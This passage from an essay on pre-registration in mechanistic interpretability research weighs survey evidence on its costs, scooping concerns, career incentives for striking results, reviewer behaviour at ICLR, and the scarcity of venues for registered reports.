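Pre-registration may burden researchers beyond the hours spent on the form, because a plan can change how they work on the rest of the project. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) asked 299 researchers, mostly psychologists, who had published both pre-registered and other studies. They rated the effect of pre-registration on nine aspects of their work from 1 to 7, with scores below 4 meaning harm and above 4 meaning benefit. Total project duration averaged 3.07, so respondents generally thought that pre-registration had made their projects longer. Work-related stress averaged 3.73, which indicates a slight increase.

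The other seven averages were all on the positive side. The highest, 6.01, was for how carefully researchers had thought through the analysis, and preparatory work such as pilot studies scored 5.37, so some of the extra time may have gone into improving the research. One respondent wrote that registration "improves quality, which causes more work, as it should be". Eighty-eight percent of respondents would recommend the practice to others in their field.

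These were impressions, not measurements of how long the projects took. A researcher who lost an afternoon and one who lost a month could have given the same score. The survey may also have missed the people most likely to dislike registration. About 65% of the invited authors with experience of registration completed it, compared with 2.8% of those without. Among the 56 respondents without experience, 45% would recommend registration, but only 7% would consider it for their own future work.

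A second survey of psychologists, *Registered report: Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* (2023), asked 94 people who had never preregistered a study what worried them about doing so, and asked 190 people who had preregistered one what problems they had encountered.

| Concern | Worried those who had never registered | Happened to those who had |
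|---|---|---|
| High time costs | 62% | 45% |
| Too little flexibility | 54% | 15% |
| Someone else taking the idea and publishing first | 37% | 5% |
| Not knowing what to include | 30% | 41% |

Experience confirmed the worry about time more often than the worries about flexibility or competitors. Not knowing what to include was the only one of these problems that was encountered more often than it was anticipated. This problem would probably be worse in interpretability, which has no widely used pre-registration form, and a first registration might take much longer than a few hours. However, the two columns describe different people, and those who worried most may have avoided registering for that reason.

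The animal researchers in the study by Priboi and colleagues also complained about time and paperwork. They already have to file detailed licence applications for their experiments, and many saw registration as more bureaucracy. Interpretability researchers seldom face anything comparable, so a short form would burden them less, though they would perhaps be less used to it.

### Flag-planting and scooping

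Competition also gives researchers a reason to flag-plant, which means rushing out a result to be first with it. Søgaard and colleagues note that reviewing makes the problem worse, because a corrected version of an existing study is harder to publish than a flawed study that is the first of its kind.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues think registration could ease this pressure. Once a journal has provisionally accepted a plan, researchers can take as long as they like over the study without worrying that a competitor will publish first. Those without provisional acceptance can register their plan privately and show reviewers the time stamp if somebody else publishes a similar idea. This protects them against the suspicion of copying, but reviewers still don't have to treat their result as new.

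Socart believes registration could instead lead researchers to claim ideas earlier. He imagines two researchers, Ann and Bob, who have the same idea for testing language models. Ann hurries to run the experiments, while Bob hurries to register a plan. Zeny, who favours registration, prefers Bob's approach because rushed experiments are more likely to contain mistakes. Socart replies that Bob has claimed the idea with much less work, and that if his claim discourages Ann and he never finishes, nobody tests it. If both had gone ahead, each would have been a check on the other.

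One answer is to let Ann pursue the idea that Bob registered. Van Miltenburg and colleagues welcome such parallel studies, because agreement between them shows that a finding is robust. But Socart points out that a better-funded laboratory could then read Bob's plan and finish before him, so cautious researchers would stop registering. Zeny suggests giving both an equal chance. Socart says reviewers would then have to treat work from the previous one or two years as simultaneous. At the time of the dialogue, they were told to disregard work from the previous three months, and he thinks they often ignored even that instruction.

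The debate is hypothetical, and the surveys offer little support for the fear of theft. In the psychology survey, 37% of people who had never registered a study worried about having their ideas stolen, but only nine of the 190 who had registered one said this had happened to them. In interviews by Priboi and colleagues, researchers without experience of pre-registration feared that larger groups would take their ideas, while those with experience saw it as a record that protected them.

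Psychology may be a poor guide here, though. A rival who reads a psychologist's plan still has to recruit participants, which can take months, whereas an ablation on GPT-2 small might be finished the same afternoon. But the researcher who wrote the plan can work just as fast. Someone who registers a test in the morning and runs it before evening gives competitors almost no time to act, and needs to keep the plan private only until the paper is ready.

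Researchers can already keep a registered plan private, for up to four years on the Open Science Framework and indefinitely on AsPredicted, according to Binney and colleagues. However, a researcher could privately register several contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true, and van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing prevents this kind of fraud. Søgaard and colleagues add that private plans cannot stop two groups from unknowingly doing the same study. The Open Science Framework's four-year limit makes contradictory predictions harder to hide, but researchers can sometimes withdraw a plan and may leave only minimal details of it on record.

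### Whether fast research corrects itself

Some people argue that a fast field needs pre-registration less. Søgaard and colleagues expect other researchers to correct most mistakes soon, and conclude that quick turnaround reduces the benefits of transparency and early feedback. Socart adds that slow projects can become "too big to fail", and the people running them then interpret ambiguous results too favorably.

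Zeny replies that reviewing is getting slower as the field grows, and that experiments are getting more expensive as models get larger. The second point applies to part of interpretability. Nanda notes that training a sparse autoencoder can take a while however efficiently a researcher works. A design mistake in such a study wastes more than one in a ten-minute ablation, so a few hours of planning, or even a review, is easier to justify. Socart objects that reviewers are researchers too, and that reviewing plans takes time away from their own work.

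Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, draw the opposite conclusion from the speed of AI research. They argue that the volume of new papers, combined with weak standards, makes it hard for policymakers to tell reliable findings from unreliable ones, and they recommend mandatory pre-registration as one remedy. By their count, annual publications in information and computer science rose 72% between 2019 and 2024, from 475,933 to 818,642, compared with 34% in economics and 20% in psychology. These figures cover all of computing and don't show that individual projects have become faster, but more papers do mean more claims for other researchers to check.

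It therefore matters how quickly interpretability researchers correct one another. Wang and colleagues, for example, published their 87% score for the 26-head circuit in 2022, and in 2024 Miller and colleagues showed how strongly it depended on the procedure. The correction took two years even though the model was public, the experiments needed little compute and the original paper was famous. In that time, other teams can build on a number without knowing how fragile it is, and less famous claims may go unchecked for longer.

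## The view that researchers are rewarded for striking mechanisms

Researchers who have a clear hypothesis and time to register a plan may still decline to do so, because the plan could keep them from producing a good paper. On this view, a surprising mechanism brings conference acceptances, attention and job offers, while a null result brings much less of all three. A fixed plan would also remove the freedom to turn an unclear result into a clear story.

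### From an unclear result to a clear story

Suppose a researcher believes that five attention heads make a model refuse harmful requests. She finds that they account for 55% of the behaviour on one metric and 90% on another. Without a registered plan, she can report the 90% and claim to have found the refusal circuit. If she had registered the first metric with a threshold of 80%, she would have to report a failure. Choosing the higher figure need not be dishonest, since by then she may believe, perhaps correctly, that its metric is better.

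The usual form of a paper adds to the pressure. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda tells researchers to build a paper around one to three specific claims, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. Projects are often a mess of results, confusions and open questions, so writing one up means leaving much of it out. He warns that this tempts researchers to ignore results that contradict the story. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, give examples of what such stories can produce, including the claim that a powerful pose builds confidence, which many members of the public still believe even though other psychologists debunked it.

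Nanda also thinks that the field overemphasises novelty, which encourages "ambitious but shaky claims over simple and rigorous insights". If someone has already made a weak case for a claim, testing it properly can seem less exciting, even though it may be more useful. He values rigorous replications and negative results, but says that the choices of many reviewers and researchers (their "revealed preferences") suggest that they disagree. One good reason for their caution, he says, is that a method can fail because the researcher was incompetent or unlucky, so a null result means little to readers who have no evidence of the researcher's skill.

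He does the work he considers most valuable and adapts it for reviewers at the end. He admits that he is in a fortunate position and that there are "real career incentives" to publish. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe the same incentives in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They write that researchers work to deadlines and try to publish as many novel papers as they can, while the "cleaning work" of checking earlier results brings little prestige and does little for a career. Neither source offers data on hiring. Competition for attention has probably grown, since Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, describes "enormous hype" and a field that grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

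Lan and colleagues also show that a clear mechanism can pass peer review before anyone has settled whether it is correct. Two teams published contradictory peer-reviewed explanations of how small networks learn a type of mathematical operation. One was the study in which Nanda had confidently predicted the algorithm. A third team later concluded that both explanations were partly correct, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

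### What is known about reviewers

No one appears to have measured whether reviewers of interpretability papers prefer striking mechanisms to null results. The closest evidence comes from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers.

Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, used a language model to label the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers mentioned in a sample of 4,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. They tested which labels best predicted a review's score. Complaints about novelty and contribution had the largest weight (0.47), ahead of complaints about experiments (0.32) and methodology (0.23). The most common complaints about novelty and contribution were overlap with prior work, lack of originality and lack of a clear contribution.

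Praise for novelty had a weight of only 0.18, slightly below praise for writing or methodology. Reviewers may therefore punish a lack of novelty more than they reward its presence, which would especially hurt replications, since they overlap with prior work by design. The same may not hold for null results, because complaints about results, such as marginal gains, were not among the eleven strongest predictors. The analysis is also correlational, and adding the labels only modestly improved on predictions from review length alone.

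Reviewers may also favor fashionable topics. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, compared ten fast-growing ICLR topics with ten established topics that were shrinking or growing slowly. In 2025 the average acceptance rate was 40.5% for the growing topics and about 27.5% for the others. By 2026 the gap had narrowed, to 32.5% against about 24.6%. Papers on the growing topics also tended to get higher reviewer scores, so they may have been better papers, and Xu and colleagues had no independent measure of quality. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared reviewer scores with how much each paper later changed the direction of research. By that measure, ICLR reviewers overrated trendy subfields and underrated niche ones.

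Novelty and fashion are far from the whole explanation for why papers are accepted. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) studied more than 28,000 ICLR submissions in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* and found that acceptance was also associated with clear writing and with prompt, substantial replies to reviewers. But it is easier to write clearly about a mechanism that works than about a test with ambiguous results.

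Reviewers who read only the paper also have few ways to tell whether an appealing story is true. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that evaluates mechanistic interpretability research by running its code. On 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people, the system agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when it worked without the code or without running it. The experts, three of the paper's own authors, needed 2.2 hours per project even with a checklist, and few conference reviewers are likely to spend that long on code.

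Language models now write many peer reviews, which could make matters worse. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that a detection company flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. The paper suggests that a model trained on a literature in which over 85% of results are positive may be poor at recognising failure, but nobody has tested this.

None of these studies can show how reviewers treat null results, because authors may submit so few of them. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) observes that authors are reluctant to report negative results and journals select against them, and that the two effects are hard to separate. Authors may withhold null results because they expect rejection, which leaves that expectation untested. An experiment could separate the effects by giving reviewers two versions of an interpretability paper, identical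 except for whether the circuit passes its test.

### A worked example of the payoffs

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a striking result adds 10 points to a researcher's career and a null result adds 2. The chance of a striking result is 0.3 if the researcher registers a plan, and 0.6 if they can still choose the metric, threshold and prompts after seeing results.

| | Striking result | Null result | Expected value |
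|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered study | 0.6 × 10 = 6.0 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Registered study | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 4.4 |

Registering lowers the study's value to the researcher by 2.4 points, or about a third. A few hours spent on a form would be trivial by comparison. The next table shows how large each of several changes would have to be to close the gap on its own.

| Change | Value at which registration breaks even |
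|---|---|
| Readers value a registered striking result more highly | 18 instead of 10, or 1.8 times as much |
| Guaranteed publication makes a registered null result worth more | About 5.4 instead of 2 |
| Readers discount an unregistered striking result | 6 instead of 10 |
| Readers value all null results more, registered or not | 10 instead of 2 |

The last row is perhaps surprising. If every null result were valued more highly, researchers who do not register would benefit too, because they also get some. Raising the value from 2 to 5 would shrink the gap from 2.4 points to 1.5, but the gap would close only if a null result were worth as much as a striking one. The extra reward can favour registration only if it depends on having registered, as it does when a journal accepts a plan in advance.

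The discount in the third row may be more realistic than it looks. Half of the unregistered striking results in the example exist only because of analytic freedom. If those results are worthless and readers know how common they are, a fair value for an unregistered striking result is 5, not 10. An unregistered study would then be worth 3.8 points and a registered one 4.4, so researchers would gain by registering if readers were sceptical enough. However, some of the extra results might be genuine, because a researcher who changes the metric sometimes picks a better one. Readers also can't easily learn how much analytic freedom a typical team uses, and an unregistered paper looks normal when almost nobody registers.

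How much a researcher loses by registering depends on how much analytic freedom raises the chance of a striking result. If it raised that chance only from 0.3 to 0.4, registering would lower the expected reward by 0.8 points, and a premium of about 27% on registered positive results would make up the difference. No one has estimated these probabilities for interpretability. Miller and colleagues obtained a wide range of scores for one circuit, and Mahale drew conflicting conclusions from one model and task, which suggests that the effect of analytic freedom could be large.

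### Published models of scientists' incentives

The example treats the researcher as someone who weighs payoffs, as does a formal model by Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*. Their researcher has limited resources and decides how much to spend looking for new effects, how much to spend confirming old ones and how large to make each exploratory study. Journals publish exploratory studies only if the result is statistically significant. Confirmatory studies are large and can be published either way. The career value of the researcher's output is

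γN<sub>E</sub> + 1 − e<sup>−φ(N<sub>E</sub> + N<sub>C</sub>)</sup>

where N<sub>E</sub> is the number of published exploratory studies and N<sub>C</sub> the number of published confirmatory studies that count. The bonus for novelty is γ, and φ sets how quickly additional papers lose their value. The formula contains no direct penalty for being wrong.

With values taken from biomedical research, the researcher does best by spending most of the effort on small exploratory studies with a 10% to 40% chance of detecting a real effect (their power). About half of the published conclusions are then wrong. For example, suppose 20 of 100 hypotheses are true and a false one passes the test 5% of the time. At 15% power, the researcher detects 3 true effects and reports 4 false ones. At 80% power, the researcher detects 16 true effects and still reports 4 false ones.

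Interpretability researchers have less reason to use small samples, because new prompts are very easy to produce. But trying several analyses has a similar effect. If the researcher ran five independent analyses of each hypothesis at 80% power and reported a finding whenever any of them succeeded, about 18 of the 80 false hypotheses would pass, along with nearly all of the 20 true ones. Almost half of the reported findings would be wrong despite the large samples. In practice, analyses of the same data overlap, so there would be fewer false findings than this. Registering a single analysis for each hypothesis would bring the number of false findings back to about 4.

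Researchers don't have to calculate any of this for the incentive to work. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) argues that researchers who get more positive results have an advantage whether or not the results are true, and that methods that produce false positives can spread even if nobody adopts them on purpose. In interpretability, a student might learn a supervisor's favourite metric without knowing that it tends to give high scores.

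*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) is more optimistic. Earlier analyses had suggested that careless work would persist even if laboratories were rewarded for replications and penalised for papers that failed to replicate. Stewart and Plotkin added theory to their model by letting laboratories choose between two sets of hypotheses, one more likely to be correct than the other. Careful work then prevailed, even without replication. This is only slightly reassuring for interpretability, where researchers often have little theory for judging which mechanisms are plausible before they look.

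The history of psychology suggests that bad incentives can slow registration without preventing it. Bell and Kampman cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to HARKing. Psychologists therefore had much to lose from registering their plans, yet many began to do so after well-known findings failed to replicate. Nobody has run a comparable survey in machine learning, though Bell and Kampman think it would be easy. Interpretability may now be having a milder crisis, and the blog post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* uses the word "crisis" for the state of the field's recent work. Such a crisis could make researchers more willing to change their habits.

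### How the field receives negative results

Nanda's experience contradicts the claim that researchers get little credit for null results. He writes that mechanistic interpretability "has a healthy culture" and that he has received only positive feedback for publishing negative results. He also thinks that exaggeration is a poor strategy even for a selfish researcher, because experienced researchers, whose opinions matter most, can usually spot it.

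These remarks are compatible with his complaint about reviewers, because the two groups are different. Specialists who read a negative result on a forum may be grateful to learn that a method doesn't work, while a reviewer at a general machine-learning conference may know little about the method and see only a paper without a contribution. Praise from specialists can help a researcher find a job in the field, but a student who needs accepted papers to graduate may not be able to rely on it.

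Interpretability researchers are clearly willing to publish bad news about a favourite method, since several teams have reported disappointing findings about sparse autoencoders. Nanda's team reported that the autoencoders compared poorly with ordinary probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in language models whose weights are still random, which implies that such features alone don't prove that a network has learned anything.

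But sparse autoencoders were among the field's most popular tools, so negative results about them were themselves striking. Far fewer people would be interested in a report that a proposed circuit in a small model recovers 60% of a behaviour instead of 80%. Nanda is also one of the best-known researchers in the field, and readers are unlikely to blame a failure on his incompetence. Researchers who don't publish a null result never find out how others would have received it, so a shortage of complaints is weak evidence that null results are well received.

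Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, point to a venue for unexpected negative results, the workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better at the NeurIPS conference. They want negative results to become an established part of the field, which suggests that in 2024 such results were not. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* found that 71% of papers of all kinds rejected by ICLR disappeared from the scholarly record.

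Some of the gap in rewards may be fair. In the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues, Socart argues that negative results are rare in language research because they are harder to establish. A researcher can show that a technique can help with a task by finding one setting where it does, but showing that it cannot help would require trying every implementation, architecture and dataset. Zeny agrees that general negative results are difficult to establish, but replies that published papers often overgeneralize their positive results too.

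Socart's argument applies better to general interpretability claims than to specific ones. "Sparse autoencoders do not improve probes" is a general claim that would need many experiments to establish, whereas a single experiment can refute "These 26 heads recover at least 80% of the behaviour on these sentences" as easily as confirm it. Registration pushes researchers towards specific claims, so it makes null results easier to establish, though it doesn't make readers care about them.

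### Whether registration would favour safe hypotheses

Van Miltenburg and colleagues say the main advantage of registered reports is that they avoid publication bias, and psychologists who use the format have published more null results. Søgaard and colleagues suggest that registration could instead make the bias worse. If reviewers still prefer positive results, they may approve the plans most likely to produce them, and researchers will learn to propose small, predictable improvements. The bias would then affect which questions researchers ask, where it is harder to see than in unpublished results. Lash and Vandenbroucke made a similar complaint in epidemiology, that prespecified hypotheses often "take little risk, invoke little imagination".

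The invented payoffs show how this could happen even without reviewers. Suppose there is also a safe question, with a 0.9 chance of a modest result worth 5 points and a 0.1 chance of a null result worth 2, for an average of 4.7. A researcher who is free to leave the risky study unregistered prefers it, because it averages 6.8. One who has to register everything prefers the safe question, because the risky study averages only 4.4 when registered. If guaranteed publication raised the value of a null result to 5.4, the researcher would prefer the risky study again, because it would average 6.8 and the safe question about 5.0.

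*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) models the difference between reviewing completed work and reviewing proposals. A scientist who privately thinks a surprising hypothesis is likely can test it and persuade reviewers with the results. If reviewers judge the proposal instead, the scientist has to satisfy people who don't share that belief and have seen no evidence for it. Reviewing proposals therefore discourages risky research. This is consistent with an experiment by Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, in which reviewers scored mock grant proposals and a proposal's risks predicted its score more strongly than its strengths did. However, a funder loses money when a project fails, whereas a journal that accepts a sound plan loses little, so reviewers of registered reports might be more tolerant of risk.

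Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, reaches the opposite conclusion by asking what happens to failures. In the simplest version of his model, a risky project is worth

π × [pσ<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p)σ<sub>0</sub>]

to a researcher's career. Here π is the researcher's reputation, expressed as the probability that others assign to the researcher being competent, and p is the chance that a competent researcher succeeds. The other two terms are the chances that a success (σ<sub>1</sub>) or a failure (σ<sub>0</sub>) stays on the public record. Suppose p is 0.4 and successes always stay on the record. If only 10% of failures do, the project is worth 0.46π. If a journal promises to publish whatever happens and 90% of failures stay on the record, it is worth 0.94π. A safe project worth 0.8π would beat the risky one before the change and lose to it afterwards.

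Lukyanov predicts that registered reports will lead researchers, especially those with strong reputations, to take more risks, and that a smaller share of their risky projects will succeed. These predictions still need to be tested as journals adopt the format. His model treats a failure that nobody sees as a total loss. That is reasonable for a two-year project, but an interpretability researcher whose ablation fails can shelve it and try another the next day.

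Both models could be right. Reviewers might reject the riskiest plans, while the researchers whose plans they accept become bolder. Self-registration has neither effect because it involves no reviewers or journal. Its main danger, as in the payoff example, is that researchers who expect to report whatever they find will choose questions with safer answers.

Socart also worries that people who have publicly committed to a hypothesis may become more attached to it and interpret ambiguous results in its favour. If the first results are negative, they also face the extra work of amending the plan and gathering enough evidence for a firm negative conclusion. He suggests that pre-registration discourages risk-taking, much as carrying a fragile vase makes a person walk where they might otherwise have run. Søgaard and colleagues do not measure these effects. In interpretability, a numerical threshold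 leaves less room for favourable interpretation than a loosely worded hypothesis, and a researcher who registers only a project's last test can still take risks while exploring.

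## The view that there is nowhere to submit a registered report

A registered report removes much of the risk of committing to a plan, because the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. Almost no AI journal or conference offers this format. On this view, interpretability researchers rarely pre-register because the venues they care about have never invited them to. The shortage of venues is real, but anyone can time-stamp a plan without one, so it is less clear that the shortage explains why so few people do.

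### A survey of twenty AI journals

For his *AI Magazine* column *The Case Against Registered Reports*, Gundersen (2021) searched the Center for Open Science's list of journals that offer registered reports. The list then had more than 250 entries, but only a handful of the journals focused on computer science, and none was dedicated to AI, his own field.

Gundersen then visited the websites of the twenty highest-ranked AI journals in the Scimago ranking and noted what each one offered or encouraged.

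| Practice | Journals out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Encourages authors to share code | 18 |
| Encourages authors to share data | 18 |
| Awards badges for open research | 0 |
| Offers registered reports | 0 |

AI editors had evidently accepted some of the reforms that other sciences adopted after their replication failures, such as sharing code and data. But authors share these after the experiments are over, so editors can encourage sharing without changing how they review papers. Language researchers showed a similar preference. In the same year, Van Miltenburg and colleagues noted that their field had discussed reporting quality much more than pre-registration.

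Gundersen's survey covered only twenty journals and left out conferences, where most machine-learning research appears. He read the journals' submission guidelines but didn't try to submit anything, so he could have missed an option that a journal did not advertise. Søgaard and colleagues cite him for the claim that no AI venue supported pre-registration, but he found only that none of the twenty journals supported registered reports.

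Gundersen also searched *Royal Society Open Science*, which publishes both AI papers and registered reports, for an AI paper that was a registered report, and found none. This result is more relevant to the venue argument than the row of zeros, because at least one journal was already offering the format to scientists in general, and AI researchers had apparently not used it.

Gundersen then considered and rejected six reasons why AI might not need registered reports. He rejected the claim that AI research is mostly theoretical because he and a colleague had found, in an earlier survey, that 81% of the research at top AI conferences was experimental. He answered the claim that the field is already rigorous with examples of results that later researchers could not reproduce or trust, including many recent results on recommender systems and deep reinforcement learning.

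A third possible reason was that psychologists designed registered reports for a problem that AI doesn't have. Gundersen answered that AI is more than a hard science of experiments on deterministic computers, because it also involves people and society. That answer is weak for much of interpretability, because an ablation on GPT-2 small involves no people. A better answer is that researchers choose the procedure even when the computer is deterministic, and in Mahale's study of GPT-2 small that choice often changed the conclusion.

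Despite the title of his column, Gundersen admitted at the end that he could not build a case against registered reports. He thought journals should offer them for confirmatory experiments, but not for theory or for research meant to generate hypotheses. He suggested that someone could do novel research by submitting the first registered report in AI, then asked where they would submit it.

### What has changed by 2026

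Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, so it is unclear how many of the twenty journals have since changed their policies. Even if several have, the effect on interpretability research might be small, because its researchers publish mainly at conferences and workshops, on forums and on company websites. The large machine-learning conferences review finished papers.

A team that wants referees to assess its plan can look outside the field. PCI Registered Reports reviews plans independently of journals, and its guidelines have a section on studies of existing data. That section would matter in interpretability, where the model and often the prompts exist before the study begins. But the service would still have to find reviewers who understand ablation, and a recommendation from a body that few machine-learning researchers know might do little for a student's career.

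Two specialist journals set out new policies in autumn 2026, and neither offered to review study plans. One is the Alignment Journal, discussed below. The other, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), covers training AI systems by reward and is not an obvious venue for interpretability research. Its new schedule does, however, remove one of the main obstacles that Gundersen described.

### Two reviews and one deadline

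A registered report needs two reviews, one of the plan and one of the finished paper. Gundersen pointed out that most AI conferences have only one review cycle, with a deadline that every author must meet. Suppose a conference takes submissions each May and announces its decisions in September. A team submits its plan in May, gets approval in September, and finishes the experiments in October. It must wait until the following May to submit the results, and gets a final decision that September, 16 months after submitting the plan.

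Gundersen considered a conference with several review cycles a year, so that authors could submit the plan in one cycle and the results in a later one. This would pressure authors to finish before the last cycle. If a team didn't finish, the organisers could publish its plan without results, but he thought descriptions of unfinished experiments in the proceedings would confuse readers. He also noted that annual conferences exist to spread results quickly, and concluded that registered reports probably belong in journals.

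The Reinforcement Learning Journal used to review its papers as conference submissions, with one deadline a year. In October 2026 its editors began accepting submissions throughout the year. They plan to publish a volume every quarter, and authors whose papers they accept by about May 2027 will present them at that year's conference. The editors aim to decide within eight weeks but warn that they may take longer when many papers arrive at once.

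A two-stage review could fit this schedule. A team that submitted a plan on 1 November would have a decision by the end of December. If the experiments took two months, the team could submit its results at the end of February and have a second decision in late April, in time for the conference. If the experiments overran, the paper would go into a later volume, and nobody would have to publish a plan without results. The editors have not proposed this, and their reviewers judge completed manuscripts. But their new system shows that a machine-learning community can keep its annual conference without making every author meet the same deadline.

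### The workshops of 2019, 2020 and 2021

Gundersen did not mention that machine-learning researchers had already tried the format. The first trial was a workshop at the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). Its call for papers, *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?* (2019), invited authors to test a new model of publication and peer review. The organisers acknowledged that benchmarks, standard tests on which researchers compare their systems, had helped the field progress, but complained that reviewers could be tempted to favour small improvements on them over other scientific merits.

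The bibliography VisionBib lists seven papers from the workshop, on subjects such as compressing GIF images and filling in missing parts of a picture. According to the conference's list of papers, Alex Hernández-García and Peter König wrote one of them. Hernández-García later helped to organise the 2021 workshop, which suggests that at least one author thought the format was worth promoting.

The next trial took place online in December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. *The pre-registration experiment*, the organisers' description of the event, calls it a full pilot study. It adds a second complaint about the existing system, that researchers usually leave out negative results, so other groups waste time repeating the same failures. This complaint applies to interpretability as much as to the rest of machine learning, while the one about benchmarks applies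 mainly to comparisons of methods.

Authors submitted an ordinary paper with a protocol in place of experimental results, and would follow the protocol if reviewers accepted the paper. Without results, they had to persuade reviewers with theory or evidence from earlier work. Reviewers judged those arguments and the design of the experiment. The 2021 workshop used the same procedure, and *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (2021), from the organisers' website, gives its timetable.

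| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Authors submit proposals | 19 September 2021 |
| Reviewers assess them | 20 to 27 September |
| Authors reply to the reviews | 1 to 8 October |
| Organisers announce decisions | 22 October |
| Authors submit final versions of proposals | 1 December |
| Workshop | 13 December |
| Authors submit full papers with results | Early May 2022 |

This timetable avoids the single-deadline problem by moving the second review outside the conference. Authors discussed their plans at the workshop and sent their results to a separate proceedings volume months later. The first review took just under five weeks, shorter than the eight assumed in the earlier calculation. Authors then had about six and a half months to run and write up their experiments, far longer than many interpretability experiments need. The organisers described the second phase as a selection too, so authors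 with an approved proposal apparently still had to pass another review.

Both NeurIPS workshops produced a volume in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, although Søgaard and colleagues believed that they had led to no publications. The first volume, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, edited by Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), contains 23 papers and a preface. The second appeared in 2022, with a preface by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues. The mistake is small, but it makes the trials look like a failure, when 23 completed papers is a respectable result for a pilot.

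Judging by their titles, most of the 23 papers propose or compare methods for tasks such as generating video, tracking objects and estimating hand pose. A few titles mention a hypothesis or question about how networks behave. The closest to interpretability is probably *On the Low-density Latent Regions of VAE-based Language Models*, which concerns the internal space where one type of language model encodes text. None of the papers appears to test a circuit or similar mechanism, which is unsurprising because the mechanistic community was then publishing mostly on blogs and forums.

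In *The pre-registration workshop*, their proposal for the 2021 workshop, the organisers Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called the pilot successful and reported that several people had asked them to repeat it, which they took as a sign of strong interest. They had every reason to be positive in a proposal. At the 2021 workshop, three authors from the previous year gave talks, and a panel discussed what the 2020 authors had thought of the process. The programme also had ten slots for three-minute presentations. If these went to that year's accepted proposals, the second workshop may have been smaller than the first.

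Neither description includes the number of proposals submitted or accepted, so we can't calculate what share of accepted proposals led to the 23 papers. The promise of publication worked well if reviewers accepted 25 proposals, but if they accepted 60, many of the other 37 teams may have dropped their studies after a disappointing result, in which case publication bias would have returned.

NeurIPS does not seem to have hosted another workshop in the series, and the organisers do not appear to have explained why. Too few authors may have taken part, or the organisers, who had jobs in research, may have moved on. Because the workshops depended on volunteers, they could have ended without anyone deciding that the idea was bad.

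The need to argue from theory or past evidence would also have favoured some interpretability studies over others. A test of the 26-head circuit would have been easy to justify with evidence from the original paper, but a proposal to find out how a new model represents its assistant persona would have given reviewers hardly anything to assess.

### A new journal that turns most interpretability findings away

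The Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors in October 2026, publishes research on the scientific foundations of understanding and steering AI systems. One of its senior editors, Daniel Murfet, studies how structures develop inside neural networks during training. Several of the journal's features would suit registered reports. Its founders want to experiment with peer review, it pays its reviewers, and it accepts submissions all year.

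The editors also say they would like more negative results. Their examples include impossibility proofs, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the authors can explain. Most of these are theoretical. A counterexample is a definite result, but when an ablation comes out below its threshold, researchers may not know what went wrong.

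Ordinary interpretability findings are unlikely to reach a reviewer. The editors decline a paper without review if it reports findings about a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They want claims that would still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. "These 26 heads produce most of GPT-2 small's performance on this task" would fail that test, and so would a carefully registered attempt to check it. A proof that mean ablation identifies the right components under stated conditions could pass, with the GPT-2 experiment as an illustration.

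A paper showing that the 26-head claim is false would be a harder case. It would refute a published result, which the editors welcome, but its finding would concern only one model, so it would probably need a wider lesson about the method to be accepted. In that case, a registered test of the circuit would have a chance of acceptance if the circuit failed in an instructive way and almost none if it passed. This is the reverse of the usual publication bias, but acceptance would still depend on the result.

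In the comments on *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon* (2026), one of the organisers wrote that the journal did not yet plan to accept replications of empirical work because the team wanted to keep its initial scope narrow and theoretical. The organiser personally thought replication mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, but saw a strong general argument for it and left the decision to the editorial board.

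### The exchange about judging papers on their design

In the same comments, a reader asked whether the journal planned to accept papers based on their experimental setup instead of their results, to reduce publication bias. Riedel, a managing editor, replied that the board would decide but that the idea was probably "low priority" given its cost. Riedel expected publication bias to affect the foundational work the journal wanted less than it affects psychology or economics, and thought registering experiments for such work would be "more like pre-registering numerical math papers". The reader accepted this for a journal with that focus.

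David Reinstein, who works on The Unjournal, a project that commissions expert evaluations of research, was more favourable. He said he was no expert in the field but expected registered reports to have some value for costly computational experiments. He also raised a different bias, saying that researchers who promote AI's capabilities may report only their successes and that some people accuse safety researchers of picking out the most alarming failures. Reinstein later co-wrote two of the journal's own announcements.

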